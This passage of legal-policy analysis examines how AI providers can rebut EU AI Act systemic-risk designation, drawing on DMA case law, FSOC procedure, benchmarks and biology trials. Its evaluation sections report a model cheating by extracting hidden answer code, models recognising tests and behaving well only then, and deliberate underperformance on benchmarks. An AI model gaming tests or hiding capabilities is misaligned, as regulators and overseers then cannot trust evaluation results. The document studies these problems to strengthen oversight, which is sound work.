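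The Commission will probably give the provider a draft decision, access to the file and time to respond, as it has promised to do for rejected rebuttals. Giving a provider less would be hard to justify when the Commission itself has started the case. The provider may not get an oral hearing, since written comments are normally enough under EU law.

Access to the file is the clearest advantage over FSOC's procedure. After an alert, the provider should ask to see it, because Article 90 requires it to describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. Article 52(4) refers to alerts about a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, but the designation must be based on the criteria in Annex XIII. A provider could therefore accept that the panel had found such a risk and still argue that the model doesn't meet those criteria.

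The provider may not get to see the evidence it most needs. High-impact capabilities are judged relative to other models, so the Commission may use unpublished test results to compare the provider's model with competitors' models. If those results are business secrets, the provider might receive only a summary, and would have as much trouble checking the comparison as MetLife had with FSOC's analysis. In EU competition cases an independent hearing officer settles disputes over access to the file, but Article 52 doesn't provide for one.

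The Commission, like FSOC, both investigates and decides. But its members normally vote only once, after the provider has commented on a draft, so they have not formally committed themselves before hearing from the provider. The AI Office staff who prepare the draft may be as attached to it as FSOC's staff were to theirs, and no two-thirds voting requirement protects the provider. The Commission also does not publish dissents, whereas FSOC's published dissents in Prudential's case showed outsiders where its members disagreed.

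If the Commission fails to hear the provider, the EU courts will annul the designation only if the provider shows that the outcome might have been different had it been able to comment. The provider should therefore keep a record of the evidence it would have submitted. Unlike a provider awaiting a decision on a rebuttal, a provider whose model is below the compute threshold doesn't have to carry out the extra duties while the Commission considers its comments, because those duties begin only with the designation.

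| | FSOC | Commission under Article 52(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 60 days before the vote on Stage 2, then at the start of Stage 2, when the record is complete and with the proposal | None in Article 52; the Charter requires the Commission to disclose its case before deciding |
| Access to evidence | List of main public sources in Stage 1 and a written explanation of the proposal; no discovery | Access to the file, except confidential information and business secrets |
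| Hearing | Written hearing on request; oral hearing at FSOC's discretion, generally granted | Written comments; normally no right to an oral hearing |
| Reasons | Written reasons with the proposal and the final decision; published explanation | Written reasons to the provider; Article 52 requires a public list of models but not published reasons |
| Time limits | 30 days to request a hearing, 30 to hold it, 60 to decide; shorter limits in an emergency | None in Article 52; probably at least ten working days to comment, except in urgent cases |
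| Vote | Two-thirds of voting members including the chair, for both the proposal and the final decision | No special majority; the Commission acts by a majority of its members |

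## How strong a rebuttal has to be

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider that wants to rebut the compute presumption has the burden of proof, so if the evidence leaves the Commission unsure, the model keeps its systemic-risk status. The Article does not make clear what the provider must prove or how convincing the proof must be.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, is the best guide to the rest. This EU law on large online platforms has a very similar rebuttal clause. The Commission has decided several rebuttals under it since 2023, and the EU courts have reviewed some of those decisions.

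### The wording of Article 52

The European Commission's consolidated text requires the provider to show that its model presents no systemic risks "although it meets that requirement", meaning the requirement to have high-impact capabilities. Read literally, the clause covers only a provider that concedes its model has these capabilities but argues that it still presents no systemic risks. The Commission interprets the clause more broadly in its guidelines, which also let a provider argue that its model lacks the capabilities.

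"Sufficiently substantiated" refers to the support for an argument. A provider can't meet this standard just by asserting that its model is weak at chemistry. The Commission needs evidence it can check, but the Act doesn't say how much is sufficient.

"Exceptionally" could be just a prediction that few rebuttals will succeed, because most models above the threshold will be among the most advanced, or it could be an instruction to the Commission to demand unusually strong evidence. The difference will matter more as ordinary models cross the threshold and good rebuttals become common.

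The phrase "due to its specific characteristics" limits a provider's reasons to features of the model itself, such as its architecture, its training data or the kinds of output it produces. Arguments that compute is a poor measure of capability, or that the extra duties cost too much, apply to every model above the threshold, so they can't show how the provider's model differs from the others.

Under Article 52(3), the Commission "shall reject" arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated "and" the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks. Taken literally, this requires rejection only if a rebuttal fails on both counts. The Act doesn't cover an argument that is well supported by evidence but doesn't demonstrate the absence of systemic risks. The Commission will presumably reject such an argument too, but the wording gives the provider some basis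 for asking the Commission to look further first.

### The matching clause in the Digital Markets Act

The DMA puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that have a significant impact on the EU market, provide a service that is an important gateway between businesses and users, and have an entrenched position. The law presumes that a company meets these conditions if it reaches certain thresholds. The main ones are a market value of at least €75 billion or annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company that meets the thresholds can contest the presumptions under Article 3(5).

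| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52(2) and (3) |
|---|---|---|
| When the company argues | "with its notification" | "with its notification" |
| What it presents | "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" | "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" |
| How often this should succeed | "exceptionally" | "exceptionally" |
| Permitted reasons | "the circumstances in which the relevant core platform service operates" | "its specific characteristics" |
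| What it must show | It doesn't meet the requirements for a gatekeeper | The model doesn't present systemic risks |
| When the Commission can refuse | The arguments "do not manifestly call into question" the presumptions | The arguments are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" its claim |
| Further inquiry | A market investigation | None in Article 52 |

The AI Act omits the DMA's word "manifestly", which suggests a lower standard. But under the DMA, a company that casts serious enough doubt on a presumption can obtain an investigation, then use it to establish that it isn't a gatekeeper. Article 52 of the AI Act has no such intermediate stage, so an AI provider has to establish its conclusion in a single step, often before the model exists.

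### Rebuttals the Commission accepted

The Commission can accept a DMA rebuttal outright, reject it outright, or open a market investigation, as Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* explains. In September 2023 the Commission accepted outright the rebuttals for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. It investigated Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service, and designated none of them.

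All these services had enough users to meet the thresholds, so the dispute was about whether businesses depended on them. The deciding facts were probably these:

- **Gmail and Outlook.com:** email runs on open standards, so a business can reach a Gmail user from any other email service.
- **Samsung's browser:** it had a small share of web browsing and relied on a browser engine that Google develops.
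- **iMessage:** businesses in the EU made little use of it to reach customers.
- **Bing and Edge:** people used them far less than Google Search and Chrome, although Microsoft promotes both through Windows.

Each of these facts is specific to the service and explains why it was less important than one would expect from its large number of users. Even after a rebuttal is accepted, a competitor may try to challenge the decision in court. Opera, which makes a rival browser, has asked the EU's General Court to overturn the decision on Edge. The court heard the case in October 2025, and one of the issues was whether a competitor can bring such a challenge, according to LexisNexis' *Opera v Commission at the EU General Court* (2025).

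### The rebuttal ByteDance lost

ByteDance owns TikTok, which had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. The company argued that the figures gave a false picture of its position. The Commission rejected its arguments without an investigation and designated ByteDance in September 2023. The General Court upheld that decision in July 2024 in *Bytedance v Commission* (T-1077/23).

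ByteDance argued that it earned too little in the EU to have a significant impact there. Its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, and it met the alternative threshold only because of its market value, which came mostly from its business in China. The Commission called the low turnover irrelevant. The court disagreed, because low turnover could help show that a company had only a limited presence in the EU. The argument still failed, because ByteDance hadn't shown that anything prevented it from using its wealth to strengthen TikTok in Europe.

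ByteDance also argued that businesses didn't depend on TikTok because they could reach its users elsewhere. Its lawyer said at a later hearing that 70–80% of those users were also on other platforms, according to Foo (2026) in *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*. The General Court considered it normal for people to use several social networks. Many already had Facebook and Instagram accounts when TikTok arrived and could be expected to keep them. The Commission had also found that users spent significantly more time on TikTok than on other social networks.

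According to Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling*, the court let the Commission disregard the company's more general arguments, about the aims of the DMA, because they didn't relate to the thresholds.

ByteDance lost mainly because its facts, even if true, did not rule out TikTok being an important gateway. Even if a company earns little in Europe and its users also visit its competitors, businesses may still need it to reach those users.

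ByteDance argued that raising doubts should be enough to obtain an investigation. The General Court set a stricter standard, requiring arguments that show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question. It based this on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". It also said that the Commission would be wrong to demand evidence that rebuts a presumption once and for all, and accepted that a company can use arguments without figures, as long as they relate directly to the presumptions.

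### The appeal and later judgments

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. On 15 October 2026 Andrea Biondi, the advocate general who advises the court on the case, recommended dismissing the appeal. The judges don't have to follow such opinions, but they do in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. A news search in late November 2026 found no final ruling.

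Schrepel (2026) points out in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that Biondi keeps the "high degree of plausibility" standard but calls the General Court's use of "exceptionally" unfortunate. Biondi requires the arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". If the Court of Justice also gives "exceptionally" little weight, AI providers will have a good argument that the same word in Article 52 doesn't raise their standard of proof either. Biondi also thinks the Commission must open a market investigation once a company's arguments are strong enough, although the word in the DMA is only "may".

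Biondi also argues in the opinion that a company must submit all its rebuttal material with its notification and can add nothing later. If the courts read the same words in the AI Act that way, the Commission could refuse test results that a provider sends afterwards to support its forecasts. The comparison is imperfect because the DMA gives the Commission a short deadline, which leaves little time for new evidence, while Article 52 sets no deadline.

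A judgment on Meta in June 2026 is more helpful to companies. The Commission had designated Meta on 5 September 2023 for services including Messenger and Facebook Marketplace. The General Court upheld the designation for Messenger because Meta's arguments weren't strong enough to require an investigation. But it annulled the designation for Marketplace, because Meta had limited the number of listings per user five weeks before the decision, and the Commission had relied on data from the previous three years without analysing the effect of that change. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026), the underlying rule is that the legality of a decision depends on the facts and law at the time the EU institution adopts it.

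That rule fits poorly with the Commission's plan to compare an AI model with its competitors as they stood on the day of notification. If the Commission takes eight months to decide and the leading models improve in that time, a provider could argue that the comparison is out of date. The Marketplace ruling doesn't settle the point, because it concerned what kind of service Marketplace was, not a rebuttal. But it suggests that the Commission would be unwise to ignore a major change it knows about.

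Apple lost its court challenges under the DMA in July 2026, as the South China Morning Post's *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026) reported.

Companies can also dispute the count behind a threshold. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sets a threshold of 45 million monthly users. The provider of the video platform Stripchat claimed about 31 million, while the Commission used about 62 million. The provider had subtracted the 49% of visitors who left after one page, but the Commission thought the underlying figure already excluded enough of them. According to The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), the General Court held in October 2026 that the Commission could reject the adjustment if it gave sufficient reasons, and didn't have to calculate a better one itself. An AI provider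 that claims to be just under 10^25 operations should expect similar treatment if it can't defend its method.

### What carries over to AI models

The burden of proof and the need for specific arguments carry over almost unchanged. The DMA's preamble also rules out arguments about economic efficiency. The Commission would probably likewise reject a provider's argument that its model is valuable for medical research, because a useful model can still present systemic risk.

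An AI provider could easily repeat ByteDance's main mistake. It might show, for example, that its model scores poorly on a general knowledge test. That score alone wouldn't rebut the presumption, because the model might still be among the best at finding security flaws in software. The provider has to explain why its evidence is hard to reconcile with high-impact capabilities.

The evidence for platforms and for models is very different. The Commission can check records of a platform's position, such as the number of users, the time they spend and the businesses that sell through it, and compare them with competitors' figures. A model's dangerous capabilities may not show in ordinary use. Finding them takes elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, and a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. A provider seeking to escape the status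 has an incentive not to try hard. "A high degree of plausibility" is therefore harder to reach for a model than for a browser, even if the legal standard is the same.

### When the authority has to make the case

FSOC has no threshold that shifts the burden to the company, so FSOC has to assemble the evidence however large the company is. A company that submits nothing may still avoid designation if FSOC's case is weak, whereas an AI provider that submits nothing keeps its status.

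The word "could" in FSOC's legal test makes its burden of proof lighter than it looks. An authority that has to prove something easy may be in a stronger position than one that relies on a presumption the company can easily rebut.

Apple's iPadOS didn't meet the DMA's user thresholds, so no presumption applied, and the Commission designated it only after a market investigation, as LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025) describes. The Commission likewise has to justify a designation under Article 52(4) of the AI Act using the Annex XIII criteria. The International Center for Law & Economics, a critic of the DMA, objects that companies seem to face a heightened standard when they contest the DMA's presumptions, while the Commission seems to need only sufficient indications to designate a company below the thresholds.

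### The case for a high bar and for a low one

A presumption saves time only if it is reasonably hard to rebut. If raising doubts were enough to rebut it, every provider would raise some, and the Commission would have to investigate each model from the beginning. The provider also knows far more about its model than the Commission does, so it makes sense for the provider to produce the evidence.

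Wrongly accepting a rebuttal can also do more harm than wrongly rejecting one. If the Commission wrongly rejects a rebuttal, a company spends money on tests and security it didn't need, whereas a wrong acceptance may leave a model that could help someone build a biological weapon without those precautions. A wrong acceptance would also be hard to discover, because it releases the provider from the duty to test for systemic risks.

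The case for a low bar depends on how well compute predicts capability. Suppose 80% of the models above the threshold are among the most advanced, and a provider submits a test result that is four times as likely to come from an ordinary model as from one of the most advanced. The probability that its model is among the most advanced falls from 80% to 50%, and rejecting the rebuttal is still reasonable. If only 10% of the models above the threshold are among the most advanced, the same result brings the probability below 3%. A standard that made sense when the threshold was new can become far too strict if the threshold stays the same while more ordinary models exceed it.

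A high bar may also protect entrenched companies by burdening their challengers. According to Courthouse News, ByteDance told the Court of Justice that the DMA's presumptions were catching challengers as well as entrenched firms, and the Commission replied that it had to act before a platform became untouchable. That reply is less persuasive for an AI model that is well behind the leaders. A platform can become entrenched as it gains users, but a finished model doesn't catch up unless someone develops it further. The provider may then have to notify the Commission again.

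The strength of the evidence required should therefore depend on what the provider claims. If it claims that its model is well behind the leading ones, good comparative tests should be enough, without proof that the model is harmless. The Commission can compare the models, and a mistake does limited damage because more capable models are already available. A provider that concedes high-impact capabilities but claims that its model is safe for some other reason should need much stronger evidence, because a mistake would exempt one of the most capable models from the extra duties. The word "sufficiently" in Article 52 leaves the Commission room to treat the two claims differently.

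## What evidence could show that a model does not present systemic risk

A provider that contests the compute presumption can argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but still presents no systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) supports the second argument, as it reads Article 51 as requiring both high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk as the Act defines it.

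A provider can support the first claim by comparing its model with the leading ones. To support the second, it has to show that a very capable model won't contribute to several kinds of serious harm, which no single test can do. Weak evidence is unlikely to succeed in either case. For the first claim, the European Commission asks in its guidelines whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a word that appears in the Digital Markets Act but not in Article 52.

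### Comparison with the leading models

A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of tasks, which makes it the natural evidence for a claim about relative capability. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) explain how a regulator could use benchmarks this way. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

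They took the scores of more than 30 models on four public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores that captures most of the variation between models. The weights are 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. To calculate a model's overall score, a tester writes each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by that benchmark's weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25.

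The regulator chooses a reference model on the edge of the leading group, and that model's score becomes the cut-off. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the cut-off is 0.99.

Suppose a model gets 68%, 42%, 55% and 85% on the four benchmarks. Its score is 0.84, below the cut-off. If better prompting raised its GPQA-diamond result by five percentage points, its score would be 1.00 and it would count as having high-impact capabilities. A model close to the cut-off can therefore change category because of how someone ran the test.

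GPT-4o is far behind today's leading models, so a provider would now face a much higher cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. They would also drop a benchmark once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum, because it can no longer distinguish the leading models from the rest. To save money, they suggest testing in stages, so that a model with a low score on MMLU-Pro (they use 65% as an illustration) needs no further tests.

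A big practical advantage of comparing models is that testers don't have to bring out the most each model can do, as long as they make the same effort with every model. But companies often publish scores obtained with many attempts or elaborate prompts. A provider that compares those scores with a single plain run of its own model will make the model look further behind than it is. The study therefore proposes a fixed procedure, which includes averaging three runs on most of the question benchmarks.

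A provider could also score low on purpose, by training the model to fail or by testing it carelessly. Hobbhahn and colleagues think concern for reputation will deter some of this, since customers see the same benchmarks. That deterrent works only if the provider has to file the scores it publishes. Hobbhahn and colleagues also propose that the regulator's result should prevail if it is substantially better than the provider's and the regulator used the provider's stated method.

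Even an honest comparison provides little evidence about a specific dangerous skill. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) explains that the EU's code of practice lists specific capabilities and tendencies that providers must evaluate. An average of knowledge, mathematics and programming scores doesn't measure whether a model can escape its developer's control or help someone carry out a cyberattack. Joint Research Centre (2025) researchers reviewed about 110 studies and found shortcomings in AI benchmarking more generally. Still, a model that is far behind in every general field is unlikely to lead in a dangerous one unless its developer trained it specially for that field, so the provider should disclose any such training.

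### Tests for dangerous capabilities

In a dangerous-capability test, a model attempts a particular harmful task, or a harmless one that requires the same skill. Success shows that the model has the capability, but a model that fails may still have it if the testers didn't find the right prompt, give it the right tools or let it try often enough.

When a model fails a test, it may lack the capability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. Testers can make the second explanation less likely by using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, connecting it to software tools, allowing it many attempts and training it briefly on similar tasks. If it still fails, the provider has a much better argument than if the testers had only asked a public chatbot a list of questions.

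Good access doesn't guarantee a clear answer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

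The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result then depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
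| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. If a regulator set a limit of 24 hours, the model would be below it under the first method and above it under the other two. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring honest work, but a model that can break into its test environment has shown a skill that matters for systemic risk.

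METR nevertheless concluded, mainly from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore didn't think the model could fully automate AI research. That conclusion is useful under OpenAI's safety framework, which reserves its highest risk level for extreme capabilities, but it wouldn't help in a rebuttal under the AI Act, because a model that matches the most advanced models has high-impact capabilities by definition.

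The same problem affects METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR judged that model a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, with an estimated time horizon of 162 minutes and a range of 75 to 350 minutes. This reasoning is sensible if the earlier model was safe. But a small improvement on a leading model is probably also a leading model, and a provider that reasons this way for every release may overlook the total change.

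### Trials with people

A controlled trial can show whether people achieve more with a model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

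The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so the trial tested what the models themselves could contribute. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

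Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A provider could not use this result alone to prove that the models made no difference, because the AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

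The main difficulty was that few people in either group completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that effect would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had.

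Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. The participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. More skilled people might have got more help. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the process into separate tasks, so success in the trial wouldn't show that someone could do everything alone.

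A large enough trial that found no effect would be strong evidence that a model doesn't help novices with the tasks tested. It would provide little evidence about experts or about other risks, such as cyberattacks. It would also be hard to use in a notification, because most providers have to file one before they have a finished model for participants to use.

### Narrow purpose and training data

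If a model can do only one kind of task, its provider may not need a rebuttal. The European Commission accepts that a model can exceed its compute criterion for general-purpose models and still fall outside the category. Its examples include models that only transcribe speech, increase the resolution of images, play chess or predict the weather. To support the argument that its model can do only one kind of task, the provider can describe the training and present tests in which the model performs badly at other tasks. The product's stated purpose isn't enough, because a model sold for customer service may also be able to write software.

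A provider can't treat specialisation as evidence of safety, since some narrow models are dangerous because of what they specialise in. The developer of ESM3, a model for analysing and designing proteins, used about 10^24 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it, because it could help with certain stages of creating a biological threat. The Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is general enough, which is doubtful because the Commission gives a weather model as an example of one that isn't.

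The content of the training data is more relevant to a broad model. If a developer removes all advanced virology from the data, this is a specific characteristic of the model, as Article 52(2) requires, and a reason to expect poor results in virology. It doesn't prove that the model is harmless in virology, because the developer may have missed some documents, the model may infer part of what it wasn't taught, and a user can give it the missing papers. Testers therefore need to let the model search for information and to measure how much of the missing knowledge brief extra training restores. Even if the model still performs poorly, the provider has addressed only one source of systemic risk.

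### Limited reach

Having few users may reduce the harm from some of a model's risks, but not all. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and they are mainly concerned with bias. A slight political slant in a chatbot's answers matters little if a thousand people use it, but it could affect public debate if tens of millions do, even if the model isn't especially capable.

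One malicious user may be enough to cause serious harm with a capable model, so a provider can't rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities by showing that it has few customers. Such evidence is more useful against a proposed designation under Annex XIII, whose criteria include the number of users.

User counts can understate a model's reach. Röttger and colleagues point out that a provider may count a company that connects through the model's programming interface as one customer, even if that company's own product serves thousands of people. They recommend adding user counts from the companies that run such products, and they reject downloads, search volume and media mentions as substitutes. They also expect monthly figures because usage can change quickly, so a provider that relies on low reach should expect to keep reporting it.

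### Outside evaluation

An outside evaluator has less reason than the provider to want a low score, and may try methods that the provider's own staff didn't consider. But it usually depends on the provider for access. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

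A provider could hire three evaluators and submit only the most favourable report. The Commission could reduce this problem by asking for every outside evaluation the provider commissioned, including unfinished ones. It should also be able to speak to the evaluators without the provider's approval and repeat the most important tests.

Independent evaluators can all miss the same risk if none of them has enough access to the developer's systems. For example, METR says that checking whether a model has learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a traditional evaluation before release doesn't provide.

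### Why a pass can mislead

Poor elicitation is the simplest reason for a false pass. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and could then behave well only during tests, although recognising a test doesn't mean that it will cheat. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

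Some good results are hard to interpret. METR took some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR says it might become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. A regulator would need to know why the behaviour improved before counting the improvement in the provider's favour.

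Better tools can also make an accurate result out of date. In the biology trial, the models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology systems make fewer such errors. If an outside company built the tool that made the result out of date, a provider whose rebuttal had succeeded might not know, and so might not notify the Commission again.

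### A hypothetical example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change a regulator's estimate. In an example with invented numbers, the regulator starts with a 0.9 probability that a model above the threshold is risky, meaning that it presents systemic risk. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time, and a risky one 30%.

Suppose that out of 1,000 models, 900 present systemic risk and 100 do not, and that 270 of the risky models and 95 of the safe ones pass a test. The probability that a model that passed is risky is 270 / (270 + 95), or 0.74. Passing is evidence of safety, since it lowers the probability that the model is risky from 0.90 to 0.74, but the model is still much more likely to be risky than safe.

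If a better test passes only 5% of risky models, a single pass lowers the probability to 0.32. Two tests that each pass 30% of risky models can also help, but only if their errors are independent. In that case, 9% of risky models pass both, and the probability falls to 0.47.

Now suppose that a quarter of the risky models recognise every test of this kind and behave harmlessly during it. These 225 models pass both tests. The other 675 each have a one-in-fifteen chance of passing each test, so 30% of all risky models still pass any single test. But 228 risky models now pass both, and the probability is 0.72, hardly better than after one test.

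| Evidence | Risky models that pass | Safe models that pass | Probability that a model that passed is risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 900 | 100 | 0.90 |
| One test that passes 30% of risky models | 270 | 95 | 0.74 |
| One test that passes 5% of risky models | 45 | 95 | 0.32 |
| Two independent tests, each passing 30% | 81 | 90 | 0.47 |
| Two tests with the same blind spot, each passing 30% | 228 | 90 | 0.72 |

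A third test of the same kind would leave the probability that the model is risky at about 0.72, because models that passed the first two by deception would pass the third the same way. Two independent tests that each pass only 5% of risky models would bring that probability down to 0.02. Improving one test and adding another that works differently is therefore better than running many similar tests.

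The biology trial shows that passing a real test can be weak evidence that a model is safe. A trial of that size would miss a doubling of the odds 64% of the time. If the regulator treated a doubling as risky and kept the other assumptions of the hypothetical, a finding of no significant difference would lower the probability that the model is risky only from 0.90 to 0.86.

Nobody knows these error rates exactly, but testers can estimate them by trying their methods on models they know have the capability, including some they have trained to hide it. If the testers miss the capability in 6 of 20 such models, the Commission has some basis for estimating a miss rate of 30%. Without such a check, the provider can't say whether its pass is closer to the second row of the table or the third.

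### Whether safeguards should count

The European Commission treats safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons, as a way to comply with the extra duties and not as grounds for a rebuttal. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission treats human oversight similarly in its draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems, as a legal requirement that doesn't change a system's classification.

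There is a reasonable case against this rule. Article 52(2) concerns whether a model presents systemic risks, and the public uses the model with its safeguards in place. The biology trial was run with the classifiers off, so it probably overstated the help an ordinary user would have received. Letting safeguards affect the classification would also reward companies for investing in them. If safeguards can never affect it, a company that has spent years making them reliable gets the same status as one that has done almost nothing.

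The main objection is that a successful rebuttal could remove the duty to keep the safeguards it relied on. Once the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the extra duties under Article 55 no longer apply, and the provider could weaken a filter that customers dislike.

The duty to notify the Commission of substantial changes would catch some of these cases. If an acceptance depended on a filter, removing the filter would clearly change the facts. But a filter can also stop working without any decision by the provider, for example when users find a way around it. A provider that no longer has to test the model or track incidents may not notice. The provider would also no longer have a duty to protect the model from theft, and a thief who copied it could run it without the filter.

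The Commission could attach conditions to an acceptance, such as regular tests, incident reports and strong security. These would recreate most of the duties the provider wanted to be released from, and Article 52 doesn't clearly give the Commission the power to impose them. The Commission would also need a good way to measure safeguards. The Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes combining capability tests with safety benchmarks, but describes current safety benchmarks as still in development.

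The Commission's rule is therefore the better one for safeguards that someone can switch off or bypass, but it shouldn't extend to every safety decision. A model that was never trained on advanced virology differs from one that was trained on it and then made to refuse questions about it. The Commission should judge a missing capability by how much work a user, a thief or the provider itself would need to restore it. If that would take a large new training effort, the absence of the capability is a characteristic of the model and should count as evidence. A gap that a few days of extra training would fill is little better than a filter. The Commission should apply the same test to capabilities that a developer removes after training.

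### What would be enough for each claim

These suggestions are ordered from the easiest claim to the hardest. They are a judgement based on the evidence above, because the Commission has published no such scale.

1. **The model isn't general-purpose.** The provider describes a training process aimed at one kind of task and shows that the model fails at a wide range of others. No rebuttal is needed if the Commission agrees.
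2. **The model is well behind the leading models.** The provider compares them on several current benchmarks, using the same procedure for each, and discloses any specialised training. The gap should be too large for better prompting or ordinary tools to close. Before training, the provider can use forecasts with an honest margin of error, if even the top of that range is clearly behind.
3. **The model is slightly behind the leading models.** The provider needs the same comparison, plus strongly elicited tests in the main areas of systemic risk. An outside evaluator should repeat the most important ones, because a modest underestimate could change the answer.
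4. **A leading model lacks one dangerous capability.** The provider gives a reason for the gap, such as missing training data, and shows that tools and extra training don't easily restore the capability. Two tests that work in different ways should support this. It would still not be a complete rebuttal, because other systemic risks would remain.
5. **A leading model presents no systemic risk at all.** The provider would need independent tests with known, low error rates for every serious risk, and large trials wherever the danger depends on how much the model helps people. None of the evaluations described here comes close to this, so the Commission should normally reject the claim.

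## Yearly reevaluation and reassessment on request

A company that loses its case against designation has to wait until the authority reviews the designation again. FSOC must do so at least once a year for every company it has designated. The European Commission has no such schedule. Under Article 52(5) of the AI Act, the provider of a designated model can request a reassessment after six months, but the Commission can decline the request.

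### How FSOC reviews a designation

Section 113(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) to reevaluate each designation at least annually, and to rescind it if the company no longer meets the legal standard. FSOC describes the procedure in Part III of its 2023 guidance. The standard is the same as for a new designation, so a company that has become much safer since it was designated may still meet it.

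The company's best guide is FSOC's written explanation of the original decision, which FSOC expects will highlight the key risks and the factors that counted most. If the company or its regulators adequately address those risks, FSOC would generally expect to rescind the designation, unless new material risks have arisen. The explanation is therefore close to a list of things to fix, although FSOC can add to that list in later reviews.

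During each review, FSOC offers the company a meeting about the scope of the work and accepts any written information the company thinks relevant. The company can also describe changes it hasn't made yet, and if it does so in detail and in good time, FSOC's representatives will try to tell it how much those changes would reduce the risks. This helps a company that is considering selling a division, since a sale is expensive and hard to reverse. The feedback presumably doesn't bind the members who later vote.

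FSOC generally concentrates on material changes since its previous review, whether at the company, in its markets or in its regulation. But it ultimately decides whether all the changes since the original designation, taken together, mean that the company no longer meets the standard. Suppose FSOC designated an insurer because it had $60 billion of short-term funding, and would see no threat below $30 billion. The insurer then cuts the figure by $12 billion a year. If each review covered only the latest year, FSOC might never end the designation, because no single year's cut is enough. But by the third review only $24 billion is left, so FSOC should rescind the designation.

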